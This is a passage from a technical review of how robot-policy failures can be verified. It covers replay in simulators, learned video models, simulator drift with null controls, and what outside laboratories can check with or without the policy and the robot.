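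In these replays, the software also tries small shifts of the object and keeps a position in which the grasp succeeds, which would spoil a test of a failure. *R2S-Eval* (2026) describes a similar procedure that makes up to eight attempts, shifting the object by as much as 1 cm along each axis and turning it to any angle, and stops as soon as the replay succeeds. This is reasonable when replaying a success, because a slight error in position can make a movement that worked on the physical robot fail in the simulator. But if the physical gripper failed because it closed 5 mm too far to the left, the search may well move the object to where the grasp succeeds and so hide the failure.

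To verify a failure, a laboratory should set up the simulated scene without using the reported outcome. *RoboSnap* (2026) replays recorded movements without adjusting object positions afterwards, while in *Recova* (2026) an AI agent adjusts the positions and contact properties until the replay matches the real camera images. The laboratory could then run a few hundred replays, varying the object's position at random within its measurement error, and report how many fail. If 90% fail, the recorded movements probably explain the failure, but if only half do, the result is inconclusive.

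*F4R* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that failures rebuilt in simulation resemble the real ones. It rebuilds failures from a robot's deployment and trains the policy on simulated variations of them. The policy then succeeded 90.0% of the time under the conditions in which it had been failing, compared with 77.5% for a method that varied the simulation broadly without concentrating on the failures. Badly rebuilt failures would presumably have been less useful for training, but this result does not show that any particular failure would recur in the simulator.

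#### Learned video models

A newer approach replaces the simulator with a neural network that predicts the camera images from a starting image and the robot's movements. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a video model on six policies from RoboArena's leaderboard, with 90 matched sessions for each policy. The predicted success rates correlated very strongly with the physical ones, at 0.983. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.920 across six tasks with a conventional simulator.

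However, a correlation between success rates is weak evidence about any single failure. If a policy fails in 30 of 90 sessions and the model also predicts 30 failures, the rates match even if the predicted failures are in different sessions. Verifying a failure requires the generated rollout to end in the same success or failure as the real one would have, which *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, calls *outcome preservation*. *WorldLine* (2026) measured accuracy on individual rollouts, and its best model was right 74% of the time. If that model is equally accurate on successes and failures, it will show a failure in about a quarter of the rollouts that actually succeeded.

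The errors also tend to overstate the robot's success. The comparison models in *DreamTrue* (2026) often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. The paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a simulator rather than a physical robot. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes the same insensitivity to failure and partly repairs it, but using the repaired model to choose between possible actions did not produce a statistically established improvement in the robot's success. A generated video of the cup in the gripper is therefore poor evidence against a reported failure.

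#### Drift in the simulator itself

A conventional simulator can also produce different results from the same inputs. Pakdamansavoji measured this with a *null control*, which replays a run up to the moment of the perturbation, changes nothing, and lets the policy continue. Of 293 replays, 283 matched the original exactly. The other ten diverged after the program recalculated which objects were touching, as it does after every change, and three of those ended with a different outcome on at least one instruction. When Pakdamansavoji left out the recalculation, all ten matched exactly.

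The null control revealed the problem because it ran the same code as a real perturbation. If it had skipped that code, all 293 replays might have matched, and the drift would have gone unnoticed in the real tests. Physical tests can use the same kind of control. For the xArm6 tests in which the controller froze the arm while an operator rearranged the objects, a null control would freeze the arm for the same few seconds but leave the objects in place. Any extra failures would come from the freezing.

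In CALVIN-MAX, the outcome changed in 3 of 293 replays, or about 1%. That is small beside losses of 4 to 10 points but large enough to matter for a report about a single case, so the laboratory should repeat the case several times even in simulation. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) similarly warns that fixing the random seed does not guarantee that a simulation will repeat exactly.

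### What an outside laboratory can check

A second laboratory often lacks the trained policy, the robot, or both. What it can verify depends on what it has.

| Available to the outside laboratory | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Film and records only | Whether the outcome meets the written criterion, and whether the counts support the claimed rate | Whether the failure recurs |
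| The policy, but not the robot | Whether the policy computes the same movements from the recorded images, and how it behaves in a rebuilt scene | How the physical arm and objects would have moved |
| The robot, but not the policy | Whether a tester can deliver the perturbation as recorded, and whether a person steering the arm can still finish the task | Whether this policy fails |
| Both | The failure rate with and without the perturbation | Whether something in the first laboratory's room contributed |

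A laboratory that has the policy should first try to reproduce its undisturbed success rate. Pakdamansavoji did this for the ten policies in CALVIN-MAX, measuring the average number of instructions completed out of five. Nine of the policies had published scores, and five of those came within 0.1 of them. The largest gap was for 3D Diffuser Actor, which averaged 1.9 instructions against a published 3.3, mostly because the time limit was 360 steps per instruction instead of the 1,200 allowed in the published test. A laboratory that skipped this comparison might have blamed a perturbation for failures caused by the shorter limit.

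If the trained policy is unavailable, a laboratory might train its own from the published recipe, but the result can behave differently. The three released versions of MoDE, another policy in CALVIN-MAX, differ in their random training seed. For changes to what the robot sees, the benefit of a late onset was 9.4 points for one version and 6.2 for another. If a retrained policy does not reproduce a failure, that therefore does not show that the original report was wrong.

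Outsiders can test a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra by sending the same images and instructions to the provider. They can't keep a copy, so they depend on the provider to keep offering the same version. They also can't tell whether the training data included material about the benchmark, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues say they could not quantify. A physical check would also be risky. The team stopped its physical robot tests after the model repeatedly issued unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 physical rollouts they kept, one fully succeeded. These rollouts did not repeat the simulated perturbations, so they can't confirm those results.

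Simulated failures are the easiest for outsiders to check if the instructions are complete. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for failures of simulated robot arms, publishes the commands and random seeds for three batches of 10,000 tests. But one of the commands starts a Windows version of the simulator, while the paper lists Ubuntu as its operating system, so someone who got different results would not know which system to try.

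To independently confirm a perturbation failure, a second team would have to replay the recorded perturbation on the same policy, with controls, and find a similar failure rate. CALVIN-MAX is a partial example. It confirmed, in a different simulator, LIBERO-MAX's finding that a change during a task lowers the success of every policy tested, but it used new cases and did not rerun any particular failure. Confirmation is possible only if the original team releases the policy, a record of at least one perturbation, and the failure counts with and without it.
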